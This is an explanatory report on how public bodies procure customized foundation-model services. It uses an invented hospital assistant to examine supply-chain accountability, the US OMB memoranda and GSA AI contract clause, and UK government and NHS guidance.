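# Public procurement and accountability for the behaviour of customized foundation models

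## How a public body comes to run a vendor's model

Public procurement is how governments, councils and health services buy what they do not make themselves. In the past few years they have begun buying services built on foundation models, the large AI models that a company trains for general use and that others adapt to particular jobs. The company that trained the model, the developer, often leaves the adapting to a contractor, the integrator. The integrator adds instructions, documents, connections to other software, filters or further training. Changing a released model's behaviour in any of these ways is called customization. Customization makes a general model useful to a hospital or a tax office, but it also means that what the developer established about the model before release may not hold for the service that a patient or taxpayer uses.

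The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023), a review of how British public bodies use these models, describes the usual supply chain. It starts with suppliers of data and computing power, followed by the model's developer, a host that makes the model available over the internet (typically Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud), the firm that builds an application on it, and the people who use the application. Systems that an organisation builds for itself often depend on such a chain too, as Brown points out in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023).

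### A hospital and its assistant

Suppose a hospital trust, the public body that runs a group of National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in England, wants an assistant to draft discharge letters to patients' family doctors. The assistant should also sort patients' messages, so that a report of chest pain does not wait behind a question about parking. The trust hires an integrator, which rents access to a developer's model through a cloud host. The host runs the model in its data centres and charges by use. The trust has a contract with the integrator but not with the developer.

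Real services come close to this. Chelsea and Westminster Hospitals has used a language model to draft discharge letters since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer the tool nationally, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026). NHS England has also promised that by April 2028 every user of the NHS App will have an AI tool that directs them to a doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, July 2026). The best technical description of a letter-drafting system is *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026). It describes a research prototype that a team at Imperial College Healthcare, a trust with five hospitals in London, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, accessed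 through Microsoft's cloud.

### The layers, from base model to update

The developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and general medical vocabulary. The developer then adds safety training, which rewards some kinds of answer, such as declining a dangerous request, and discourages others. An integrator that rents the model receives the results of both stages as one sealed product.

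The next step is to write the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request, which the doctor usually does not see. At Imperial, junior doctors and a data scientist wrote it together over three rounds and included four worked examples. Doctors refused to sign 20 of 43 drafts in the first round and 7 of 39 in the second. The prompt does not account for all of this improvement, since the team also changed which notes went in and gave the doctors a new answer to choose, "yes, with minor changes". Still, the quality of the output changed a good deal while the underlying model stayed the same.

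Retrieved documents are texts that the software looks up and pastes into the request. For the hospital, these are the patient's notes. For GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, they are passages from about 100,000 web pages that change daily, according to *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Tools let the model's output trigger actions in other software, such as moving a message to the urgent queue. GOV.UK Chat takes no actions for its users, but the hospital's assistant does, so a bad judgement about a message delays a patient without anyone having to act on it.

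Filters are separate programs that block text on its way into or out of a model. The Imperial team found that the host's default filter rejected some clinical notes because it classed their language as violent, so the team replaced the default setting with a custom one. The change was sensible, since hospital notes describe injuries, but it meant that a party that had neither trained nor hosted the model had altered a safety control. A model's developer and other public bodies can also help build the filters. Ministers told the House of Lords in March 2026 that the GOV.UK Chat team had built its guardrails with help from Anthropic, the model's developer, and from the government's AI Security Institute. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces their answer.

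Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples, perhaps several thousand of the trust's old letters. Unlike the other additions, it changes the model itself, and it can weaken the developer's safety training. The GOV.UK Chat team does no fine-tuning.

Finally, developers update, replace and retire models on their own schedule. In its record, DSIT gives the exact dated version of Anthropic's Claude behind GOV.UK Chat and says the team constantly monitors for changes that might affect the service. A service can also switch to a different developer's model. GOV.UK Chat began on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

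For the invented hospital, control and visibility fall out roughly as follows.

| Layer | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Developer; everyone else sees outputs and published summaries |
| Safety training | Developer | Developer; everyone else sees outputs and published summaries |
| System prompt | Integrator | Integrator; the trust if its contract says so |
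| Retrieved documents | The trust holds the records, the integrator chooses what to fetch | Trust and integrator |
| Tools | Integrator builds them, the trust grants access | Trust and integrator |
| Filters | Host sets defaults, integrator adjusts them | Host and integrator, each in part |
| Fine-tuning | Integrator, within what developer and host allow | Integrator; the trust if its contract says so |
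| Updates | Developer and host | Developer; the others see a notice, or only a change in behaviour |

The trust has sole control over nothing in the table, and no single organisation can see everything it lists. This causes difficulty even for a capable technical team. Government engineers working on GOV.UK Chat recorded in *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic model invocations* that Amazon's general-purpose interface did not fully mirror Anthropic's, so they often had to consult both companies' documentation to work out how a call to the model would behave.

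### What "behaving as it should" means

An alignment property is a disposition in a model's behaviour that its users rely on. For the hospital's assistant, four requirements will do:

1. When the notes do not record something the letter needs, the draft marks the gap and does not fill it with a plausible guess.
2. The assistant drafts and sorts. It never sends a letter, changes a prescription or gives a patient treatment advice, even if a message asks it to.
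3. It refuses harmful requests, such as a patient's question about a lethal dose or a staff member's request to write a medication error out of the record, and it passes them to a person.
4. It reports its own work truthfully. A draft that states "allergies checked" comes from a run in which the software actually retrieved the allergy record.

The first requirement concerns what happens when the assistant cannot get a letter right, which is a separate matter from how many letters it gets right. Imperial's figures suggest that such cases are common. For 3 of the 9 letters in the final test, the doctors needed to consult the treating team because the notes held too little information. Staff seldom write down that a task is complete, so the model had to infer which actions were outstanding, and it was often wrong. The doctors would have signed 8 of the 9 drafts, 5 of them after minor changes.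 That is encouraging on quality, though the sample is small, but none of the study's reported outcomes measures whether a draft flagged missing information.

Security means keeping out intruders and people who try to turn the system against its purpose. It overlaps with the second and third requirements when someone words a message to trick the assistant. But a perfectly secure assistant can still overstep when an ordinary patient asks an ordinary question. Data protection governs where patient information goes. The Cabinet Office's *Assist*, a record of an AI tool for civil servants, states that Anthropic never receives the service's data, because the model runs inside Amazon's environment. This protects privacy strongly but does not show how the model behaves, and a developer that receives no data from a service cannot notice its model misbehaving there.

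### Checking and answering

Verification means gathering evidence that a system behaves as required, whoever gathers it. Accountability is a duty to explain the system's behaviour to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who calls the party that hears the explanation the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) divides Bovens's account into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

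Verifying a tool's behaviour and settling who answers for it can each happen without the other. The dispute over the Chelsea and Westminster tool shows the difference. The Royal College of GPs, which represents family doctors, asked for verification through an independent safety evaluation in real clinical settings, published in full. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, reported being assured that a human would sign off each letter. Sign-off settles who answers for the letter, but it verifies only one letter at a time and depends on how carefully a doctor, who may be tired, reads it. The Imperial evaluators took about ten minutes per case. The signing doctor also cannot see the system prompt, the filter settings or recent model updates.

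The kinds of accountability differ by forum. The integrator is contractually accountable to the trust, which can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract. Legal accountability is to courts and regulators, and the trust cannot waive it on a patient's behalf. Political accountability is to the trust's board, ministers, Parliament and the press, and its sanctions are embarrassment, lost office and cancelled programmes. DSIT's public record of GOV.UK Chat mostly serves political accountability, because it names a senior responsible owner, the Director of Products and Services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against reducing accountability to liability, which concerns who must pay compensation. A patient may care more about learning why the letter was wrong, which a settlement can leave unexplained.

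### The stages of a purchase

In a public purchase, the trust has several chances to ask for verification or settle who is accountable, and most of them come early.

The process begins with the *requirement*, a document describing what the trust wants. If it specifies "accurate discharge letters" but doesn't mention gaps in the notes, the trust will struggle to insist later on how the system handles them. In the *tender*, suppliers bid and the trust scores them against criteria it has announced. Bidders often demonstrate a prototype built on whichever model is current. At *award*, the parties sign the contract, which sets out whether the trust may read the system prompt, who pays for testing, and which terms the integrator must pass on to its subcontractors (known as flowdown). The trust relies mainly on flowdown to bind the host and the developer, and it works only if they agree to the terms.

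*Acceptance* follows delivery. The system must pass an acceptance test before the trust takes it into service or pays. This test is the obvious place to check the four requirements, though buyers often lack the skills to do so. It covers only one combination of layers on one date, so the trust then relies on *change control*, the procedure for proposing, approving and re-testing changes. Its protection depends on what the contract treats as a material change, meaning one large enough to require notice, new tests or consent. A new screen layout is plainly not material, but a new model version from a developer that never signed the contract ought to be, and arguably a reworded system prompt should be too. *Exit* is the end of the arrangement, when the trust needs its data, prompts and test cases back in a form that another supplier can use. If the developer retires a model, the trust can be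 forced into part of this stage years early.

Public bodies also get models by other routes. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, for the government, told the Lords in November 2025 that GOV.UK Chat reached Anthropic's models through an existing agreement with Amazon Web Services (Parallel Parliament, *Electronic Government*, 2025). DSIT's record lists the procurement procedure as an "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle". The first may cover access to the model and the second engineering help, but an outsider cannot tell from either which terms govern the model's behaviour. Other models come inside office software. NHS England is giving more than 500,000 staff access to Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant for drafting and data analysis. A hospital that receives a tool this way may never have written a requirement for it.

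### Many hands

Suppose a letter fails to mention that the hospital stopped a patient's blood thinner. A doctor may never have recorded the change. The integrator's software may have skipped the nursing note that did record it, the host's filter may have blocked the passage, or a model update may have changed how the assistant condenses long records. Because any of these could be the cause, and a doctor signed the letter, each party can sincerely blame another.

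The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this situation in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, as the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate her analysis. She found many hands at four levels: companies where no one person makes all the development decisions, separate groups of engineers who write separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware whose faults are hard to tell from faults in the code. She also identified three other barriers to accountability: treating "bugs" as natural hazards, blaming the computer, and the software industry's practice of owning its products while disclaiming liability for them. She worried that harms would accumulate without anyone taking responsibility, sometimes out of real confusion and sometimes out of evasion.

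Machine learning makes the excuse about bugs easier to accept. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose makers can attribute any missed cancer to the expected 6% of errors. The integrator can make the same excuse for the blood-thinner letter if the trust specifies only an accuracy rate. If the trust also requires gaps in the notes to be marked, it can hold the integrator to that requirement, at least where the notes lacked the relevant information.

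Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that Nissenbaum's picture of software that a vendor assembles and ships is out of date. Today's components are services that each company runs and can keep changing, and the assistant works only while several organisations' systems pass data to one another. The customer needs the provider far more than the provider needs any one customer, so providers can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms that reserve the right to alter or withdraw the service and disclaim responsibility for its use. Faults in one component can also affect the systems that depend on it. Test results for single components may not hold for the whole system, which is a good reason to evaluate both the components and the system end to end, as the team described in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) did.

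Cobbe and colleagues' most useful idea is the accountability horizon, the point in the supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. Most actors know whom they deal with directly, and perhaps one step further. The developer does not know that the trust is using its model to sort messages about chest pain, and the trust does not know how the model was trained. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no single party knows enough about both ends of the chain to assess the risks properly, and that rules may shield the party that should be accountable by placing responsibility on another.

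This argument rests on the structure of the industry, with examples, and includes no concrete remedy. Little measurement has followed, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes empirical documentation of these relationships as relatively underdeveloped. GOV.UK Chat suggests that how much a public body can see of its supply chain is not fixed. A government team assembled that service itself, so it could publish the model version, the host, the retrieval method and the checks on answers. The main thing it could not see was the developer's own training. A trust that buys through an integrator sees less, but how much less depends partly on what its contract requires the integrator to disclose.

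*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk fails to reach the user at the end of the supply chain: suppliers keep it confidential, they do not know that they have created the risk, or the risk arises from the way components interact and appears only in use. Disclosure terms in a contract can address confidentiality, but to find a risk that no supplier has noticed, somebody has to test the assembled system, and test it again after it changes. The same work would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That seems fairer than holding the trust or the signing doctor responsible for everything, but it works only if someone can establish afterwards what each party contributed.

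Two questions therefore apply to any rule, court ruling, contract, experiment or audit that bears on the hospital's assistant. Who verifies that the version running today meets the four requirements? When it does not meet them, who is accountable, to which forum, and with what consequences?

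## US federal rules and the GSA contract clause

Two sets of rules apply when US federal agencies buy AI. The first is memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. These bind suppliers only if an agency writes their requirements into a contract. The second is a standard contract term from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from. The term has been in force since October 2026. It gives a federal hospital the right to test the version of its AI assistant that doctors use. If the test goes badly, the hospital can switch the assistant off immediately, but it may struggle to make anyone pay.

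### What OMB tells agencies to ask for

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), covers agencies' use of AI, whether they build it or buy it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deploying it, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train its operators, ensure that a human can intervene, give affected people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that cannot access a vendor's model or code must test the system by other means, such as sending it questions and examining the answers. The buyer is therefore responsible for verification, and OMB lets it decide which behaviours to test.

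Its companion, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, has the same date and covers purchasing. Agencies must write contracts that let them carry out the practices required for high-impact AI, stop vendors from training on the government's non-public data without consent, and avoid dependence on one supplier. OMB also wants contracts to address AI features that a vendor adds later.

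In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), by OMB director Vought (2025), turned the order into purchasing rules for large language models, the foundation models that produce text.

The order sets out two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas" and bars its developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments that the user did not ask for and cannot readily see. Politics drove the order, but truth-seeking is close to the hospital's first requirement, that a draft letter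 mark what the notes leave out. Vought expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and a tool that summarises patients' notes is similar.

M-26-04 covers every language model that an agency procures, "regardless of the manner" in which the agency will later deploy, modify or use it. The purchase therefore needs the contract terms even if the agency plans to fine-tune the model. But this wording doesn't require anyone to assess the model again after it is modified. A footnote contains only a request that agencies consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components.

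Every solicitation for a language model must request four things:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that breach the principles.

Developers typically write the use policy and the cards for all their customers, and these documents describe the model before anyone has customized it. The hospital could therefore collect all four items without learning anything about its assistant's system prompt.

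An agency may ask for more, and Vought's list of optional requests includes the results of bias evaluations, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and the instructions that tell a model how to respond when information is incomplete. An agency can also ask a vendor that did not develop the model to disclose whatever it has added to change the model's output, such as classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. This disclosure would show the hospital what the integrator had added, and it is probably the most useful item in the memorandum for anyone worried about customization. OMB could have made it compulsory without asking developers for anything, because the integrator already has the information.

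Vought is more persuasive on why agencies cannot always learn about the underlying model. Resellers and integrators can pass on only what the developer will share. He tells agencies to take this into account but doesn't say what to do when the developer shares too little.

He does give agencies a sanction, saying they should identify the relevant requirements as material to a vendor's eligibility and payment. That supports termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a breach. The hospital would have a weaker case against a vendor that keeps trying and failing to correct the model's behaviour, because that vendor has not refused.

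The exemptions are fairly wide. They cover national security systems (though OMB encourages agencies to follow the rules there too), tools that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, products that an agency examines in an enforcement or criminal case, and test standards for general use. Models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence are also exempt from the mandatory terms, and OMB asks only that agencies check them before use. An agency can change the behaviour of a model it downloads more freely than any customer of a closed service can, so this exemption removes the mandatory terms for the models that agencies can customize most. The high-impact practices in M-25-21 still apply.

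Where practicable, agencies should add the terms to older contracts, at the latest before they use an option to extend. M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB decides otherwise, so a hospital contract with several option years could still be in force after the memorandum that prompted its terms has expired.

### How the GSA clause took shape

GSA's proposed AI clause is numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026, according to *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026). The draft was nine pages long and met strong resistance from industry. GSA published a second draft on 17 June in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information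 and Communication Technology* (2026), invited comments until 3 August, and GSA received more than 75.

The final text appeared at the end of September and became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the reporter K. Sophie Will (2026) describes the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's own published regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage federal contracts, may also add the clause to existing contracts.

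| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except inside common commercial products or as an incidental function | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document and productivity tools |
| Refusals under the vendor's own policies | Ban | Ban withdrawn | No ban |
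| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | Contractor "must ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Companies further up the supply chain | Contractor answers for their adherence | Separate terms for four roles, or written attestations | "Best efforts" to vet subcontractors; terms pass to those that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves the problem | The same | At any time |
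| Contractor's share of decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap, with the percentage left blank | At most 25% of the affected order |

GSA's drafts moved from "commercial efforts" on truthfulness to an absolute duty and back again, rather than steadily softening. The notice periods for model changes stayed almost the same. The March draft already contained the June draft's periods for testing a successor model and the same "reasonable effort" wording, although PilieroMazza, a law firm, described the June periods as far less burdensome than before.

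The June draft would have excluded a model embedded in a word processor, but the final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. Some hospitals get their assistant inside office software, as NHS staff are getting Copilot. A US federal hospital that bought such a tool through GSA would receive the clause's protections even if it had never written a requirement for the tool. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses a model only on its own internal systems.

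GSA has removed most of the executive order's politics from the text. It deleted the ban on embedding partisan judgments and cut the list of principles, although contractors must still supply documents tied to "unbiased AI principles" on request. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction to these deletions by Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University. She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried about the government's right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", because she could not tell what the phrase meant. Contractors face the same difficulty, since they cannot build a test for an undefined property.

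### What the final clause gives the buyer

The clause overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, including terms that a user accepts by clicking or browsing, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An integrator therefore cannot use its own terms to undo what it promised in the contract. But the integrator's agreement with the developer is a separate contract that the government did not sign, and GSA's order of precedence does not change it.

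Flowdown is meant to close that gap by requiring the contractor to pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. In June GSA had defined four roles (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider), with separate terms for each. The final clause drops the roles and counts a company as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or handles government data. Nvidia had argued over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

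That principle makes sense for protecting data but works poorly for governing behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, never receives the data from the British government's Assist service. A developer in the same position on an American contract would probably fall outside the definition, so the clause's terms would not flow down to it. Yet the developer's safety training does more than anything else in the supply chain to determine whether the model admits uncertainty or refuses a dangerous request. GSA's first draft was about safeguarding AI systems in general. In June, GSA added the word "data" to the title and limited the clause to models that process government data. In the final version, the terms on behaviour apply only to companies that handle that data.

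Under the GSA clause, a contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that materially weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes the output less truthful. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the contractor found. The seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, which could be months after it happened. If a contractor never looks for changes, the deadline never applies, so the duty falls most heavily on contractors that monitor carefully.

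When a contractor plans to replace or discontinue a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. Zava (2026), a technology manager, notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the final text sets a weaker duty for models that someone else controls. If the developer or host retires the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days and use best efforts to arrange access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. Most integrators rent their models, so this weaker duty will often apply.

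The most important right for verification is the government's right to run its own automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users. These tests cover the system prompt, retrieved documents, filters and anything else the integrator has added, which a developer's published scores do not. The March draft would have required contractors to provide the tools and interfaces for this testing, but the final clause requires only their best efforts to do so. The March draft also treated the government's test questions and methods as government data that it did not have to disclose, which would have made it harder for a supplier to tune a system to the test.

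The government may suspend use of the model at any time. Earlier drafts allowed suspension only for performance problems, and only until the contractor resolved them, but the final wording contains neither condition. A hospital whose model writes three bad letters in a morning can therefore stop using it without first proving a breach.

Money is harder for the government to obtain. If it ends an order for cause, meaning that the contractor broke the order's terms, the contractor can owe decommissioning costs of up to 25% of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. These costs cover taking the system out of service, not compensation for what it did while it ran. The June draft also required the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the contractor became liable. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*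 (2026) lists this among the improvements for contractors, since the March draft offered neither.

### The withdrawn ban on refusals

A sentence in GSA's March draft would have conflicted with the hospital's third requirement, that the assistant refuse harmful requests. Under it, the AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the discretionary policies of the contractor or its provider. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft came out just after the government's public break with Anthropic.

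Suppose a patient asks the assistant about a lethal dose, and the assistant declines because the developer's use policy forbids answering. The March text, read literally, would have put the contractor in breach, even though the hospital wanted the refusal. The hospital could have avoided this by writing the refusal into its own requirements, so that refusing no longer depended on the vendor's discretion. But then each buyer would have had to foresee the harmful requests that developers' general policies now cover for all buyers.

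GSA added that the ban did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that training produces. Refusals from safety training would therefore probably have remained, while those from a filter or a system prompt would not. Because the two look identical from outside, an official who saw the assistant decline a request could not have told whether the contractor had broken the rule, and the contractor might not have known either.

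GSA dropped the ban in its June draft (Wiley, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, 2026). The draft also narrowed the government's licence from "any lawful Government purpose" to the purposes of the contract. Contractors must still report weakened guardrails, but the clause does not specify which guardrails a system should have, so the hospital has to do that itself.

### Can an integrator answer for a model it does not control?

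Industry's main objection was that the clause would make contractors responsible for models they don't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell commercial products and services to the government, made this argument most fully in its letter *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that most contractors integrate or use language models that other companies own, and that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control."

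The letter gives practical reasons. Large developers offer non-negotiable standard terms and do not sign attestations for individual customers. An integrator often learns of a model change from the developer's release notes, if there are any. No language model is always truthful, so an absolute duty of truthfulness would make contractors liable for a known trait of the technology. Since a model's neutrality depends mostly on its training, an integrator could configure everything correctly and still owe decommissioning costs because of the base model's behaviour.

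Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its own platform, made the same point more angrily and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia focused on companies that publish open models. It said these companies might never see government data or have any relationship with the government, and that flowdown terms they could not meet would shut their models out of federal work. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called flowdown to the developers of open-weight models unworkable.

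Each complaint has some merit, but accepting both in full would leave nobody responsible. If the integrator cannot be held responsible for the model because somebody else trained it, and the publisher should not be because it never handles the data, the government bears the whole risk of a component it neither made nor chose. This is an example of what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands.

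GSA met much of the objection in the final clause. The Coalition had asked for a commercially reasonable efforts standard in place of absolute truthfulness, and the clause now requires reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model for accuracy. The Coalition had also complained that the June draft made contractors report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours, however trivial, and the final clause limits this to material violations. It had wanted a fixed cap on decommissioning costs, and GSA set one at 25%. The final clause also requires only best efforts in vetting subcontractors. The claim that GSA makes integrators guarantee other companies' models no longer holds under the final text.

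Part of the objection was always overstated. An integrator cannot inspect a developer's training, but it can send the same 200 test cases to the assistant every night and compare the answers. That would reveal many of the changes that the Coalition described as practically impossible to discover. The Coalition concedes in its letter that a contractor can document its own prompts, its retrieval system and samples of its output. The Imperial team improved its letters without changing the model, which suggests that an integrator controls a large part of how an assistant behaves. The final clause partly reflects this by requiring the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how someone configures and deploys the model.

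The concessions also disadvantage the buyer. American courts have not settled whether "best efforts" requires more than "reasonable efforts", but neither phrase guarantees a result. When a developer's update makes the assistant fill gaps with guesses, the integrator has probably met its obligations if it tested sensibly, reported promptly and tried to fix the prompt. It must still explain what it did, which is part of accountability. But the consequences become uncertain, because the hospital is complaining about the letters and must instead argue about the integrator's conduct.

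The Coalition's proposal that GSA negotiate directly with the leading model companies, and publish a list of those that had accepted the government's terms, might have avoided part of this. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small integrator, and an agreement with the developer would bind the one party that can change the model's training. The agreement would not verify any customized system, so the integrator would still need to answer for its own layers. But this division of labour looks better than asking hundreds of contractors to seek the same promises separately from companies that refuse to negotiate.

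### A veterans' hospital buys the assistant

In the US version of the example, the invented hospital belongs to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans. None of these rules would cover a private or state hospital unless it chose to copy them. The veterans' hospital orders the assistant from an integrator through a government-wide contract of the type for which, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), GSA intended the clause. The integrator rents the model through a cloud host, as before.

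The hospital must first decide whether each use is high-impact under M-25-21. Sorting patients' messages very likely is, because staff will read them in the order the software sets, and a report of chest pain at the bottom of the queue may wait for hours. Drafting letters is a less clear case, because a doctor signs each one and the hospital could argue that the draft is not a principal basis for any decision. It would still be wiser to treat both as high-impact, since the family doctor who receives the letter will act on it.

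M-26-04 then requires the hospital to collect the use policy, the card and the user guides, and to obtain a reporting channel. Requesting the integrator's system prompt, fine-tuning and filter settings is optional, but the hospital should do so before the award because it will have little bargaining power afterwards.

The clause protects the hospital's four requirements unevenly. Where the notes have gaps, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model acknowledge uncertainty. This duty applies to prompts that seek factual information or analysis, and a contractor could argue that a request to draft a letter seeks neither. Only the seven-day notice of weakened constraints covers the requirements that the model stay within its authority and refuse harmful requests, and the hospital has to establish what those constraints were.

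The clause gives the most support to the requirement that the system report its own work truthfully. Zava explains that the contractor must supply, through a documented interface, a summary of the system's recorded intermediate actions and the sources it retrieved, to the extent that the system performs and records these functions. If a draft states "allergies checked", a reviewer can look up whether the software fetched the allergy record. GSA notes that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but the hospital does not need one for this requirement, because the reviewer can tell from a log of what the software retrieved whether the statement was true.

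The hospital should put its own tests in the order. For example, it could build 200 sets of notes, 50 of them missing a medication record, and require the assistant's drafts to flag the gap in at least 49 of those 50. It can run these cases on the configured assistant before acceptance and regularly afterwards. If the order makes that score a condition of performance, a system that fails breaches the order, however hard the integrator tried. This is a buyer's best answer to the weakness of "reasonable efforts", and it requires no change to GSA's text.

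Six months later the developer announces that it will retire the model. In a real timetable given by Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that one version of its Claude Sonnet model would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator that used its full five business days would leave the hospital about 54 days. A 30-day trial of the successor would still fit if the integrator arranged access within roughly three weeks. The hospital could run its 200 cases on both versions and compare the results. If the new version failed, the hospital would have a few weeks to get the prompt changed or find another model. It could not keep the old one, because nothing in the clause stops a developer from retiring a model.

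A change that nobody announces is more dangerous. Suppose the host adjusts its default filter, and the assistant stops receiving nursing notes that mention violence or self-harm. The letters still read well. The integrator has not identified a weakened safeguard, so it sends no notice, and the hospital finds out only if its own tests include such notes or a family doctor complains. The hospital can then suspend the assistant the same day and demand the records. A patient harmed in the meantime is not a party to the contract and gains no claim from the cap or the notice periods.

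The clause's wording cannot establish how well any of this works in practice. GSA planned to add the clause on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, and in June Ramsden and Loring (2026) expected Schedule contractors to have 60 days after adoption to accept it. By early December 2026 it had been mandatory for less than seven weeks, too short for a record of enforcement. Evidence of compliance would have to come from contract files, test results, notices and suspended systems. Zava advises asking for samples during the pilot: a successor model that the buyer can call, a test run on the live system, and a log of what the assistant retrieved. Notices alone would be a poor guide, because if an integrator sends none in its first year, the guardrails may have held or nobody may have checked them.

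## UK government and NHS guidance

An NHS hospital buying AI works from a procurement statute, a few policies that bind central government, two NHS safety standards and a large amount of advice. It has no mandatory AI clause like the one GSA wrote for American agencies. The documents are fairly clear that the public body is accountable for what the system does. They also leave most of the verification to the public body, which has to secure the supplier's help through a contract it drafts itself.

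The documents differ in how binding they are. Courts can enforce laws. Departments must follow mandatory policy because ministers or the Treasury have told them to, and a department that doesn't comply answers to the centre of government, rarely to a court. Advice is optional, although an official who ignored it may have to explain why if something goes wrong.

### Advice on buying AI

The *AI Playbook* (UK Government, 2025) gives public servants ten principles, such as keeping meaningful human control and managing a system throughout its life. The playbook is advice, but it often uses the word "must", which can mislead. Some of the sentences containing "must" restate requirements that are binding for other reasons, such as data protection law or the rule that public-facing digital spending above £100,000 has to go through internal assurance. Others, such as the instruction to consider transparency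 before deployment, are only advice.

Under the accountability chapter, responsibility for any output or decision "always rests with the public organisation". The government advises buyers to name a senior responsible owner for each project and to trace a chain of human responsibility through the supply chain, from model developer to end user. When a public body buys AI, the contract should define each party's responsibilities and liability in detail.

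This deals with part of the problem of many hands, because a patient with a wrong letter can complain to the trust without first working out whether the integrator, the host or the developer caused the error. The trust must then recover what it can from the others, under terms it has negotiated for itself. The advice that end users should "assume responsibility for the outputs" of the systems they use is less fair, because a doctor who signs a letter without seeing the layers behind it can answer for little more than her own checking.

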